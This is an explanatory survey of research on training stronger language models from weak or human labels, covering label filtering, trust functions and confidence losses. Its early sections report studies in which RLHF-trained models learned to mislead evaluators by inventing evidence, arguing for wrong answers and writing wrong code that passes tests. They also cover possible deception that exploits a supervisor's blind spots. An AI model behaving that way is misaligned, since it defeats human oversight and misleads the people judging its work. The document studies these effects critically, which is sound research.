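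Language models seem to represent how a text looks to people. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo and Churina, 2026) studied three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and found that linear probes could predict from their activations how trustworthy people would find a text. Fine-tuning refined this signal without reorganising it, which suggests that much of it came from pretraining. Weak labels could therefore elicit this representation of apparent trustworthiness. The outcome of training would depend on whether it is more salient than actual trustworthiness, which the experiment didn't measure.

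Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same ambiguity in terms of causes. A reward model may learn to reward a feature that only accompanies what people like, which they call causal misidentification. Differences between users can also mislead the model. For example, if experts ask most of the technical questions and also prefer short answers, it may learn that technical questions call for short answers. More data of the same kind won't correct this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions. One could do this by showing people pairs of responses that differ in only one respect.

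### Does training on approval teach models to mislead?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval improves answers or only makes them more convincing. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote code. People judged the models' outputs before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

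For the reading task, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgements of such arguments or on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated what human evaluators did, and it predicted their verdicts better (a correlation of 0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. The table's last column covers only questions the model answered wrongly both before and after training.

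| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading model learned to invent better evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests even though it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

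Later work cites these results as a natural example of what human feedback does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for instance, calls them a "powerful, real-world demonstration" and gives the change in correctness under the general reward model as −1.8. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't reward answers for being correct. The training code also cut passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

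Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer Llama model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passage again, the model stayed close to chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the retrained model's remaining errors would be. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

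The original researchers defend withholding the passage in a reply included in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, another version of the critique. They argue that real evaluators don't have time to check long articles either. That fairly describes a weak supervisor, but in their experiment the student usually lacked the necessary information too, and in the corrected experiment both had it. Neither team tested a student that can read the whole passage with a supervisor that can't. This case matters most for weak-to-strong learning because only then does the student have a right answer that it could give or withhold.

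Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 percent. On a marketplace task, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, though these results don't show how much of the satisfaction came from the misleading language.

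### When two aims conflict

People usually want several things from an assistant, and these can conflict. Bai and colleagues found that some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Their data made this worse because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two replies, which showed the model what to avoid but gave it few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request.

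Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied in which cases a student yields to a second aim that competes with its supervisor's labels. The students learned harmlessness from the supervisor's weak labels for 4,000 comparisons. In one version, whenever the student already favoured a harmful response, the training loss also rewarded it for favouring that response more strongly. In another, the student trained on 4,000 helpfulness comparisons at the same time. A reference student trained on harmlessness alone.

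The researchers counted a model as knowing an item if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right response a probability of at least 0.75. They then looked at the items that the reference student got right and the student with conflicting aims got wrong. The deception score is the share of these errors that were on items the strong model knew and the weak model didn't. If the second aim caused 100 such errors, and 40 were on items that only the strong model knew, the score would be 0.4.

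With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, the scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between student and supervisor widened. The pattern also appeared when the student saw only which response the supervisor preferred, without its probabilities. Keeping only the supervisor's correct, confident labels didn't reduce the scores, while passing the labels through a model of intermediate size helped somewhat.

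Yang and colleagues suggest that strong models may perceive what their supervisors don't know and exploit it. The losses are real, but a simpler mechanism could produce at least some of them. Suppose the supervisor gives the harmless response a probability *w*. If the student currently favours the harmful response, the extra reward, which has a weight of 0.5, pulls the student's probability for the harmless response towards *w*/1.5. That value is below one half only when *w* is below 0.75, which is also the threshold for items that the supervisor doesn't know. Considered one item at a time, the training loss can hold the student at a wrong answer only on those items, whether or not the student represents anything about its supervisor's knowledge.

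The helpfulness version has no such exact threshold, but a competing aim should still override hesitant or inconsistent labels more easily. The score also rises as the stronger model knows more items. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than the number of these items, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that stronger students are more prone to deceive. The faster growth shows that losses became more concentrated in these items, but it doesn't establish intent, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their comparison without conflicting aims. A second aim can thus do the most damage where the supervisor is least able to notice it, but strategic deception remains a conjecture.

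### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Developers can define some desirable properties without asking people to compare responses. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested several of these, using a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to supervise a 410-million-parameter one. They measured fairness by how much more often a model predicted a high income for one sex than for the other. They measured robustness by accuracy on text in unfamiliar styles and on text altered to fool the model, and privacy by how often an attacker could get the model to reproduce private text from its training emails.

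The experiments compared ordinary training, training that promoted the property in the supervisor only, and training that promoted it in both models. The table shows where the student did better than its supervisor.

| Training that promoted the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar styles | Altered text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
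| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Robustness to unfamiliar styles transferred most easily, probably because the larger model had already learned much of it in pretraining. When only the supervisor received the extra training, it reached 72 percent accuracy and the student reached 75. On altered text, the same training improved the supervisor so much that the student no longer surpassed it. In further tests with a 70-million-parameter supervisor, the student also failed to surpass the supervisor on altered text, even when both models had the extra training.

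A fairer supervisor produced a fairer student, but the student became fairer than its supervisor only when its own loss also penalised the difference between the sexes. This makes sense because labels that favour one group contain a regular pattern that the student can learn. Improving fairness and robustness to altered text lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percent.

Privacy did not transfer because it depends on what a model memorises from its own training text, and a supervisor's outputs have little effect on that. Extra training reduced the share of private text that attackers could extract from the supervisor from 18 to 14 percent, but the student's share fell only from 45 to 44 percent. Training the student directly for privacy reduced its share to 26 percent. Larger models generally memorise more, and even the strong ceiling was no more private than the supervisor, so there was no gap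 for the student to recover.

### Evidence that weak labels can be good enough

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, got a much more favourable result on preferences. They trained the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M on part of HH-RLHF and used it to label the rest. They then used those labels to train students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters to write replies. A large reward model scored these students' replies about as high as those of students trained on human labels, and sometimes higher. When GPT-4 compared the two groups' replies to 100 prompts, it chose each group's about half the time. The weak labels matched the human ones for only 60.6 percent of the reply pairs.

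Tao and Li argue that accuracy on a preference test is a questionable measure when the human labels are so noisy, and that researchers should judge the replies a student model writes. In the pairs where the weak model and the human disagreed, the large reward model agreed with the weak model 44.3 percent of the time. These pairs also tended to be close calls. When GPT-4 judged each pair ten times, its most common verdict came up 66 percent of the time on average for these pairs, compared with 84 percent for pairs where the weak model and the human agreed.

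Another of their results suggests that their measure depends little on the labels. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter student on all the weak labels raised its reward score by 2.61, and training only on the labels that contradicted the human choice still raised it by 1.79. Before learning from comparisons, each student was trained to write the replies its supervisor preferred, and any reasonable reply would have helped teach an untuned model to hold a conversation. Replacing OPT-125M with much larger supervisors, including GPT-4, also made little difference. These experiments show that weak labels can be enough to produce a competent chatbot. They provide less evidence about whether a student learns the finer distinctions on which people and supervisors disagree, especially since the judges were models that may share the raters' biases.

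Large models also appear to represent ordinary human judgement well. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 assistant responses, and OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score better than individual people did (0.583 compared with 0.320). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models and people agreed more on texts where people agreed with one another, while crowdworkers were consistently less reliable. The 2026 search in which AI agents raised PGR to 0.97 on a chat-preference task is further evidence, since the student could hardly have predicted people's choices so well without the relevant knowledge. A lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain poor transfer in large models. But agreeing with the average person doesn't show that a model can tell a good response from one that merely looks good to them.

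Bai and colleagues came closest to testing that with human supervisors. On about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers who had trained it did. The study treated neither group's labels as the truth, but if the researchers were the more careful judges, the model had improved a little on its human supervisors. However, it could have done so just by averaging out the crowdworkers' random errors, and it still preferred the polished, inaccurate account of the presidential election.

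## Choosing which weak labels to train on

Without ground truth, a developer can't tell which of a supervisor's labels are wrong, but she can often estimate how reliable each one is. She can then filter out the doubtful labels or give them less weight in the loss. Both approaches lose some information, because some doubtful labels are right, and many of them belong to the harder questions.

### Asking the same question in several forms

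Guo and Yang judge a label by whether the supervisor's answer stays the same under small changes to the question. They made several versions of each question by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions and by having GPT-4o reword the GSM8K mathematics problems without changing their meaning. The supervisor answers every version, and the probability of an answer, *p*, is the share of versions on which the supervisor gives it.

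In their example, the supervisor answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5% to five versions of one question, so *p* is 0.2 for "2%" and 0.4 for each of the other two answers. The filter measures the spread of answers by their entropy, which is 0 when all five agree and about 1.61 when all five differ. Here it is

−(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 1.055

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The filter keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

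The weighting method keeps every question and multiplies the loss on each answer by

exp(*p*/*T*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*p*/*T*) over the distinct answers)

where *T* is a temperature, set to 0.2, that controls how unequal the weights are. The answer "2%" gets a weight of 0.16, and "5%" and "10%" get 0.42 each. If all five answers had agreed, each would have had a weight of 1. Over its five versions, this question has a total weight of about 1.84, compared with 5 for a question that the supervisor always answers the same way. The method therefore plays down uncertain questions as well as rare answers.

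On all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, the weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose, so high entropy helps identify likely mistakes. The effect of using entropy on students varied more. Asking each question several times also produces extra training examples, so Guo and Yang report results both with all the examples and with a sample the size of the original dataset. The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR) on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

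| Supervisor → student | Direct training | Filtered, same size | Filtered, all | Weighted, same size | Weighted, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The largest gain, from 0.39 to 0.91, and the only large loss, from 0.55 to 0.28, appear only when the training data includes additional versions of each question. With the amount of data held equal, filtering barely changed the result for either pair, so the additional versions must account for most of both changes.

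Weighting beat filtering on MMLU in all four equal-sized comparisons, but filtering was much better on ETHICS, the moral judgement task. Students trained directly on ETHICS had accuracies of 0.605–0.734. Filtering the same amount of data raised these to 0.804–0.829, while weighting raised them only to 0.706–0.764, still below the supervisors' accuracies. Doubtful labels on moral questions apparently did harm even at a reduced weight. On HellaSwag, equal-sized filtering changed accuracy by between −0.012 and +0.055, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

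Neither method needs access to the supervisor's internals, so Guo and Yang suggest using them with human labellers, though they acknowledge that people's subjectivity and biases could cause problems. A person who sees five versions of a question may repeat her first answer from memory. Asking five people avoids this, but the filter would then also discard questions on which people hold firm but different opinions.

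### Keeping only confident labels

If a supervisor outputs probabilities, they can be used to measure its confidence. Burns and colleagues trained the student on only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class with the most confident labels. Confidence was usually a good guide to accuracy, but the filter helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60 percent accuracy, and stopped helping once they were 70 to 80 percent accurate.

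This seems to conflict with the results on ETHICS, where filtering helped even though the supervisors scored 79 and 89 percent. One difference is that Burns and colleagues discarded at least 80 percent of their data, while Guo and Yang discarded half. Another is that Burns and colleagues trained their language-task students on soft labels, which already show when the supervisor is unsure, so a filter adds little. Guo and Yang trained theirs only on written answers. Soft labels can't be the full explanation, though, because Burns and colleagues found the same pattern on chess puzzles, where the student trained only on the supervisor's preferred move. They also describe these experiments as preliminary and say better tuning might change the result.

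Selecting labels by confidence worked better for preferences in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026). The weak supervisors, with 125 million and 500 million parameters, learned from 30 percent of the human comparisons in a dataset and labelled the rest. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, students trained on the most confident 30 percent of these weak labels scored higher, on average over two pairs of models, than students trained on human labels.

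Afzali and colleagues then replaced the cut-off with a weight. If the supervisor scores its preferred response *d* points above the other, the pair's weight is

2 × (σ(*d*) − 0.5)

where σ is the logistic function. A tie has a weight of 0, a one-point difference has a weight of 0.46, and a three-point difference has a weight of 0.91. With this weighting, a student could beat one trained on the full set of human labels even when people had labelled only 20 percent of the data.

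Another reward model produced these scores by comparing each student's responses with those of the same model before preference training. Each result comes from a single run. Selecting confident labels also changes which pairs the student trains on, and the selected pairs may contain clearer contrasts, which would make them better training examples whoever labelled them. Alternatively, a small supervisor may rely on length and be most confident when one reply is much longer than the other. A reward model with the same bias would then score the student highly. Telling these explanations apart would require careful human judgements of the students' responses.

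### Predicting whether a label is right

A supervisor's activations may contain information about its mistakes that its stated confidence does not. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi train a small network, the trust function, to predict from these activations whether a weak label is right. The method has three steps.

1. The supervisor answers questions from a related task for which the researchers have ground truth, and they mark each answer right or wrong.
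2. For each answer, they record the supervisor's hidden state, which is its list of activations, at the last layer and the final token of the answer. The trust function learns to predict from this list whether the answer was right.
3. The supervisor labels the new task. The trust function scores every label, and the student trains on those with the highest scores.

In a test on chess, the trust function separated right labels from wrong ones better when it used the final token of the answer than when it used the final token of the question. The area under the ROC curve, here the chance that a randomly chosen right label outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.96 with the answer token and 0.74 with the question token. The trust function therefore detects something about the answer itself, beyond how hard the question is. It also needs a fair amount of ground truth, since the area fell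 to 0.84 with 1,000 training examples and 0.76 with 100.

In the main language experiment, the researchers trained trust functions on MMLU and applied them to five other multiple-choice datasets: OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, SciQ and Social IQa. The table shows average accuracy across the five. Each form of training used the same number of examples, at most 2,000 per dataset. Direct training used a random sample of the weak labels.

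| Supervisor → student | Untrained student | Direct training | Filtered labels | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
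| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Filtering beat direct training for all eight pairs. Students trained on filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on ground truth in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

The researchers measure recovery from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. For OLMo2-13B, correct labels added 7.4 points to the untrained student's accuracy. Direct training added 0.9 points and filtering added 7.1, so their recovery was 12 and 96 percent. The supervisor scored only 43.1, so the corresponding PGRs would be 0.83 and 0.99, and even the untrained student would have a PGR of 0.81. Recovery is more informative here because it counts only the accuracy gained through training.

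About four-fifths of OLMo2-13B's average improvement with filtering came from one dataset, OpenBookQA. Its accuracy there was 54.2 percent after direct training, well below the untrained student's 65.4 percent, and 78.8 percent with filtering. The trust function was suspiciously good at judging OLMo2-1B's labels on this dataset, with an area under the curve of 1.000. It reached at least 0.996 on both ARC datasets, but only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on Social IQa.

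Overlapping data could explain this contrast. MMLU's roughly 100,000 training questions come from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, the trust function learned from ground-truth answers to many of the questions whose labels it later judged. SciQ and Social IQa therefore provide a cleaner test. Filtering beat direct training on both datasets for all eight pairs, by about 1.3 points on average. Training on ground truth beat direct training by only about 1.4 points, so filtering achieved most of the available improvement.

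A simpler filter also performed nearly as well as the trust function in many cases. When the researchers put five solved examples in the supervisor's prompt and selected labels by its ordinary confidence, the Qwen students scored within 0.6 points of those trained with the trust function. The difference was larger for OLMo2-13B, which scored 77.9 with the simpler filter and 80.9 with the trust function.

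In a mathematics experiment, Gemma3-1B supervised Llama3.1-8B on MATH problems, with a trust function trained on the easier problems in GSM8K. Training directly on the weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8 to 43.0 percent. Training on only the 500 most trusted answers raised it to 51.1 percent, close to the 51.7 percent reached with ground truth.

### Turning the student into the next supervisor

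Students trained on filtered labels can become supervisors themselves. The researchers tested this with chess puzzles, which provided enough labelled data to train trust functions and students repeatedly. They trained a larger student on filtered labels from Qwen3-0.6B, used that student to supervise a still larger one, and continued up to Qwen3-14B.

The last student in the chain solved 48.2 percent of the test puzzles. A 14B student trained on filtered labels from the original 0.6B supervisor solved 44.1 percent, and one trained on filtered labels from an 8B supervisor solved 46.1 percent. A chain without filtering reached only 39.1 percent, so most of the benefit depended on selecting the labels at each step.

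The chain also beat training on ground truth, which reached 40.0 percent, partly because a puzzle can have several good moves while the dataset accepts only one. But the choice of puzzles mattered more than the choice of moves, since the 14B student still scored 43.6 percent when the researchers kept the filtered puzzles from the 0.6B supervisor and replaced its moves with the official answers. Filtering did not match ground truth on chess for every model. OLMo2-13B reached 41.5 percent with filtered labels and 54.5 percent with correct ones.

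A trust function doesn't transfer to every new task. One trained on chess had an area under the curve of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing, while one trained on MMLU scored 0.92. A developer therefore needs ground truth for a task with the same format. She may have this for science questions, but for preferences, "ground truth" would again be a record of what people chose.

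### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Even a reliable weak label adds little if the student can already answer the question correctly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a method for estimating whether it can. The student, Qwen-14B, first learns to predict whether its own answer will be right, using ARC science questions with known answers. When the predicted probability for a new question is above 0.8, the student's answer replaces the weak label.

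For the remaining questions, the method moves the weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The new label is 90 percent the original and 10 percent a weighted average of the other labels, with more weight on questions whose representations are closer. If the original label gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the average is 0.9, the new label is 0.45.

With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA. Label selection accounted for only part of this gain. In another version, the student learned to predict whether it knew the answers to the ARC questions, but the researchers didn't use these predictions to choose labels. That version achieved about three-quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. The additional training on ARC, which used ground truth,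 must therefore have helped the student on its own.

The student's estimate of its own knowledge also became less reliable on harder tasks. After training on ARC, the area under the ROC curve was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It fell to 0.64 on Winogrande, a harder commonsense task, and to 0.48 on GSM8K, which is no better than guessing. On problems like these, the method could replace a correct weak label with a wrong answer in which the student has high confidence.

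### Purer labels or wider coverage

A stricter filter usually leaves a higher share of correct labels but covers fewer kinds of question. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, studied this trade-off with labels from simple rules, such as marking a review positive if it contains "good". They kept examples whose labels matched those of their nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's representation. On Yelp reviews, this selected more accurate labels than selecting by entropy did, for all five ways of combining the rules. Across a wider set of benchmark tasks, training on the selected examples improved accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. They chose what fraction of examples to keep using a validation set with ground-truth labels, which a weak supervisor may not have.

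Guaranteeing purity can be expensive. *Trust Functions* includes a procedure that sets the threshold using a small set of correctly labelled examples from the new task. If *n* of these pass the threshold and a share *r* of their weak labels are wrong, then with confidence 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

*r* + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

The researchers labelled 3,000 chess puzzles and used them to choose a threshold that would give 90 percent confidence that no more than 10 percent of the selected labels were wrong. About 474 of the 3,000 puzzles passed. The margin for sampling error with that many puzzles is about 5 percentage points, so at most about 5 percent of their labels could be wrong if the threshold was to meet the target. The threshold discarded 84 percent of the remaining pool. The 90 percent confidence is also overstated, because the calculation treats the threshold as fixed in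 advance when the researchers had tried thousands. After a correction for this, no threshold met the target.

Filtering weak labels for reliability makes the dataset easier as well as smaller, because it mostly discards hard examples. When Shi and colleagues kept only the MATH problems that the supervisor solved more consistently, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 percent. As the filter became stricter, label accuracy kept rising, but student accuracy rose and then fell.

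Leaving out hard examples can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of correctly labelled language examples and varied the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally increased as they allowed harder examples, though large models trained only on easy ones often did well too. On chess, training on easy puzzles improved average performance but did not improve performance on the hardest puzzles.

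Other results are more encouraging for easy examples. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, 83 percent of the mathematics problems that a trust function selected came from the two easiest groups, which made up 25 percent of the full set. Training Qwen3-4B on the selected answers still raised its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 10.9 to 22.0 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for training on ground truth. The overlap theory of Shin and colleagues may explain why such results vary. Dropping hard questions may do little harm if the filter keeps enough examples with both easy and hard cues, but purity alone doesn't show whether it has kept them.

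One way to restore coverage is to bring the discarded problems back with better answers. Shi and colleagues first trained a student on the consistent solutions, then had it solve the discarded problems and kept the answers it gave consistently. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 80.3 to 81.5 percent, which means it solved about 16 more of the 1,319 test problems. When they added the student's answers unfiltered, accuracy fell or stayed the same at every threshold they tried.

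### Mistakes the supervisor repeats with confidence

All of these filters tend to keep wrong labels that the supervisor is confident about. Suppose a person labels 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Of her 300 mistakes, 200 are hesitant guesses and 100 come from a misconception she is sure about. A filter that drops her 500 least certain labels removes all the guesses, along with 300 correct labels. Accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, but the share of labels that come from the misconception also rises, from 10 to 20 percent.

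If her guesses followed no pattern, the student could have averaged most of them out without the filter. Filtering would then have removed the less harmful mistakes and made the misconception easier to learn. This may partly explain why confidence filtering did so little for Burns and colleagues once the labels were moderately accurate.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are in language models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in 15 more random samples. As models grew larger, their other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. In Guo and Yang's method, an answer that never changes has an entropy of 0 and a weight of 1, so the method would probably treat a self-consistent error as a perfectly reliable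 label.

In tests of several error-detection methods on four models and two sets of factual questions, a measure based on the spread of sampled answers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Probes of the models' hidden states did better on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86, but still worse than on inconsistent ones, at 0.86 to 0.96. A trust function relies on the same kind of information, so it may catch some confident mistakes but would probably miss others.

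Tan and colleagues had a second model process the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its scores with those of the first model's probe. This raised the range for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Models often differ in which open-ended questions they consistently get wrong. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

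A second model could also help with human supervisors, whose hidden states nobody can record. The probe would still need examples of people's confident mistakes, marked as mistakes by someone who knows the correct answers. If the people who supply the ground truth share a misconception, the probe will learn to treat labels that reflect it as reliable.

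## Training the student to disagree with wrong labels

Even a good filter leaves some of the supervisor's confident mistakes in the training data. To be more accurate than its labels, the student must disagree with some of them, but training directly on the labels penalises every disagreement, even when the student is right. Several researchers have changed the loss so that the student can keep a high-confidence answer that conflicts with the label. Others have dropped the supervisor's labels altogether.

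### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues train the student on a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much this prediction counts in the target. The student then trains on this target with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

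Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Direct training pulls the student down towards 0.3. If the student's answer is instead rounded to 1 and given a weight α of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This is slightly above 0.8, so the student becomes a little more confident in the answer its supervisor rejected. With an α of 0.5, the target would be 0.65, so the student would lose some confidence but still answer "yes".

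Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label can move the target to the opposite side of one half from the student's answer. Even if the supervisor is certain of "no", the target for a student that answers "yes" is α. The labels can then change that answer only indirectly, through what the student learns from other items. They have the most influence early in training because Burns and colleagues start α at 0 and raise it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This warm-up gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers begin to count.

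Burns and colleagues reset the cut-off for each batch of 32 examples so that exactly half of the predictions fall above it. With a cut-off fixed at 0.5, a student that leaned towards "yes" on nearly every item would get targets that strengthened this bias. This method assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", which was true because the researchers had balanced their datasets.

If a developer used the same rule to detect dangerous requests, and only 3 requests in a batch of 32 were dangerous, the rule would harden at least 13 harmless ones to "dangerous". Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportions from the weak supervisor's predictions when the classes are unbalanced, though a biased supervisor would give a biased estimate. Balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped considerably in a few. It is practical only for tasks with a small number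 of possible answers.

### Where the confidence loss helped

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student came close to the ceiling on many datasets. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so over-tuning is unlikely to explain a gain this large on GPT-4.

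With the confidence loss, students also agreed with their supervisors less often than after direct training, mainly on items the supervisors got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the ground truth more often than they matched the weak labels it was trained on. Students also overfit less to their supervisors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points with direct training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

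Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with direct training. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, when the supervisor and student were close in ability, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. In all these cases the student's own answers are a poorer guide. The formula works the same way whether the student is right or wrong. If the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, the target at an α of 0.75 is 0.225, and training pushes the student further from the right answer.

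Burns and colleagues got their best results on reward models for preferences from generative fine-tuning, the extra training on the text of the responses, rather than from the confidence loss. On chess, they got their best results by training a series of progressively larger models, each on the labels of the one before.

### Regularizers that did not help

A regularizer is a constraint that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Since fitting the weak labels too closely is the problem, Burns and colleagues tried several standard ones in preliminary experiments:

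- penalising large weights more strongly, or randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout)
- allowing only a restricted kind of change to each layer (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA)
- averaging the model's weights over the course of training
- training a linear layer on the frozen network before fine-tuning the rest
- rewording each input and penalising the student for answering the two versions differently
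- using a loss designed for noisy labels

None of them did noticeably better than direct training. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students worse at copying their supervisors, especially early on, but did not make them more accurate in the end.

These methods may have failed because they limit how much a student changes but don't favour the intended task over the supervisor's habits. A habit such as choosing the longer answer may take only a small change to learn. Burns and colleagues add that their students were already rather bad at copying weak labels, so regularization might matter more where students copy labels well, as they might with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues also didn't tune every method fully.

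Simpler ways of rewarding confidence worked less well than the main confidence loss. Penalties that pushed the student's probability away from 0.5 helped with linear probes but were generally less effective in fine-tuning, and they did harm when the classes were unbalanced. Another version multiplied the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each answer and rescaled the results to sum to 1. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the target is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The target always shifts the student's probability toward the answer the supervisor favors, so this loss can weaken the pull of a wrong label but never reverse it. It beat direct training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss.

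### Tests on open models

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss and several alternatives on 25 datasets, with Qwen1.5-0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no room to compare the methods. Three of those four were ETHICS datasets, so the comparison provides little evidence about moral judgement. The results below cover the other 21.

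| Change to the training | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Adds the student's hardened prediction to the target, with α at 0.5 | Better than direct training on 16 of 21 datasets |
| Entropy loss | Adds the student's exact probability instead of the hardened one | No convincing gain |
| Confidence window | Trains only on items about which the student is unsure | No convincing gain |
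| Relabelling by the student | The trained student relabels the data for a fresh copy of itself, twice over | No consistent gain over the first student |
| Probes on the student's activations | Simple classifiers answer the questions, relabel the data, or remove about a tenth of it | Generally worse, with occasional gains |

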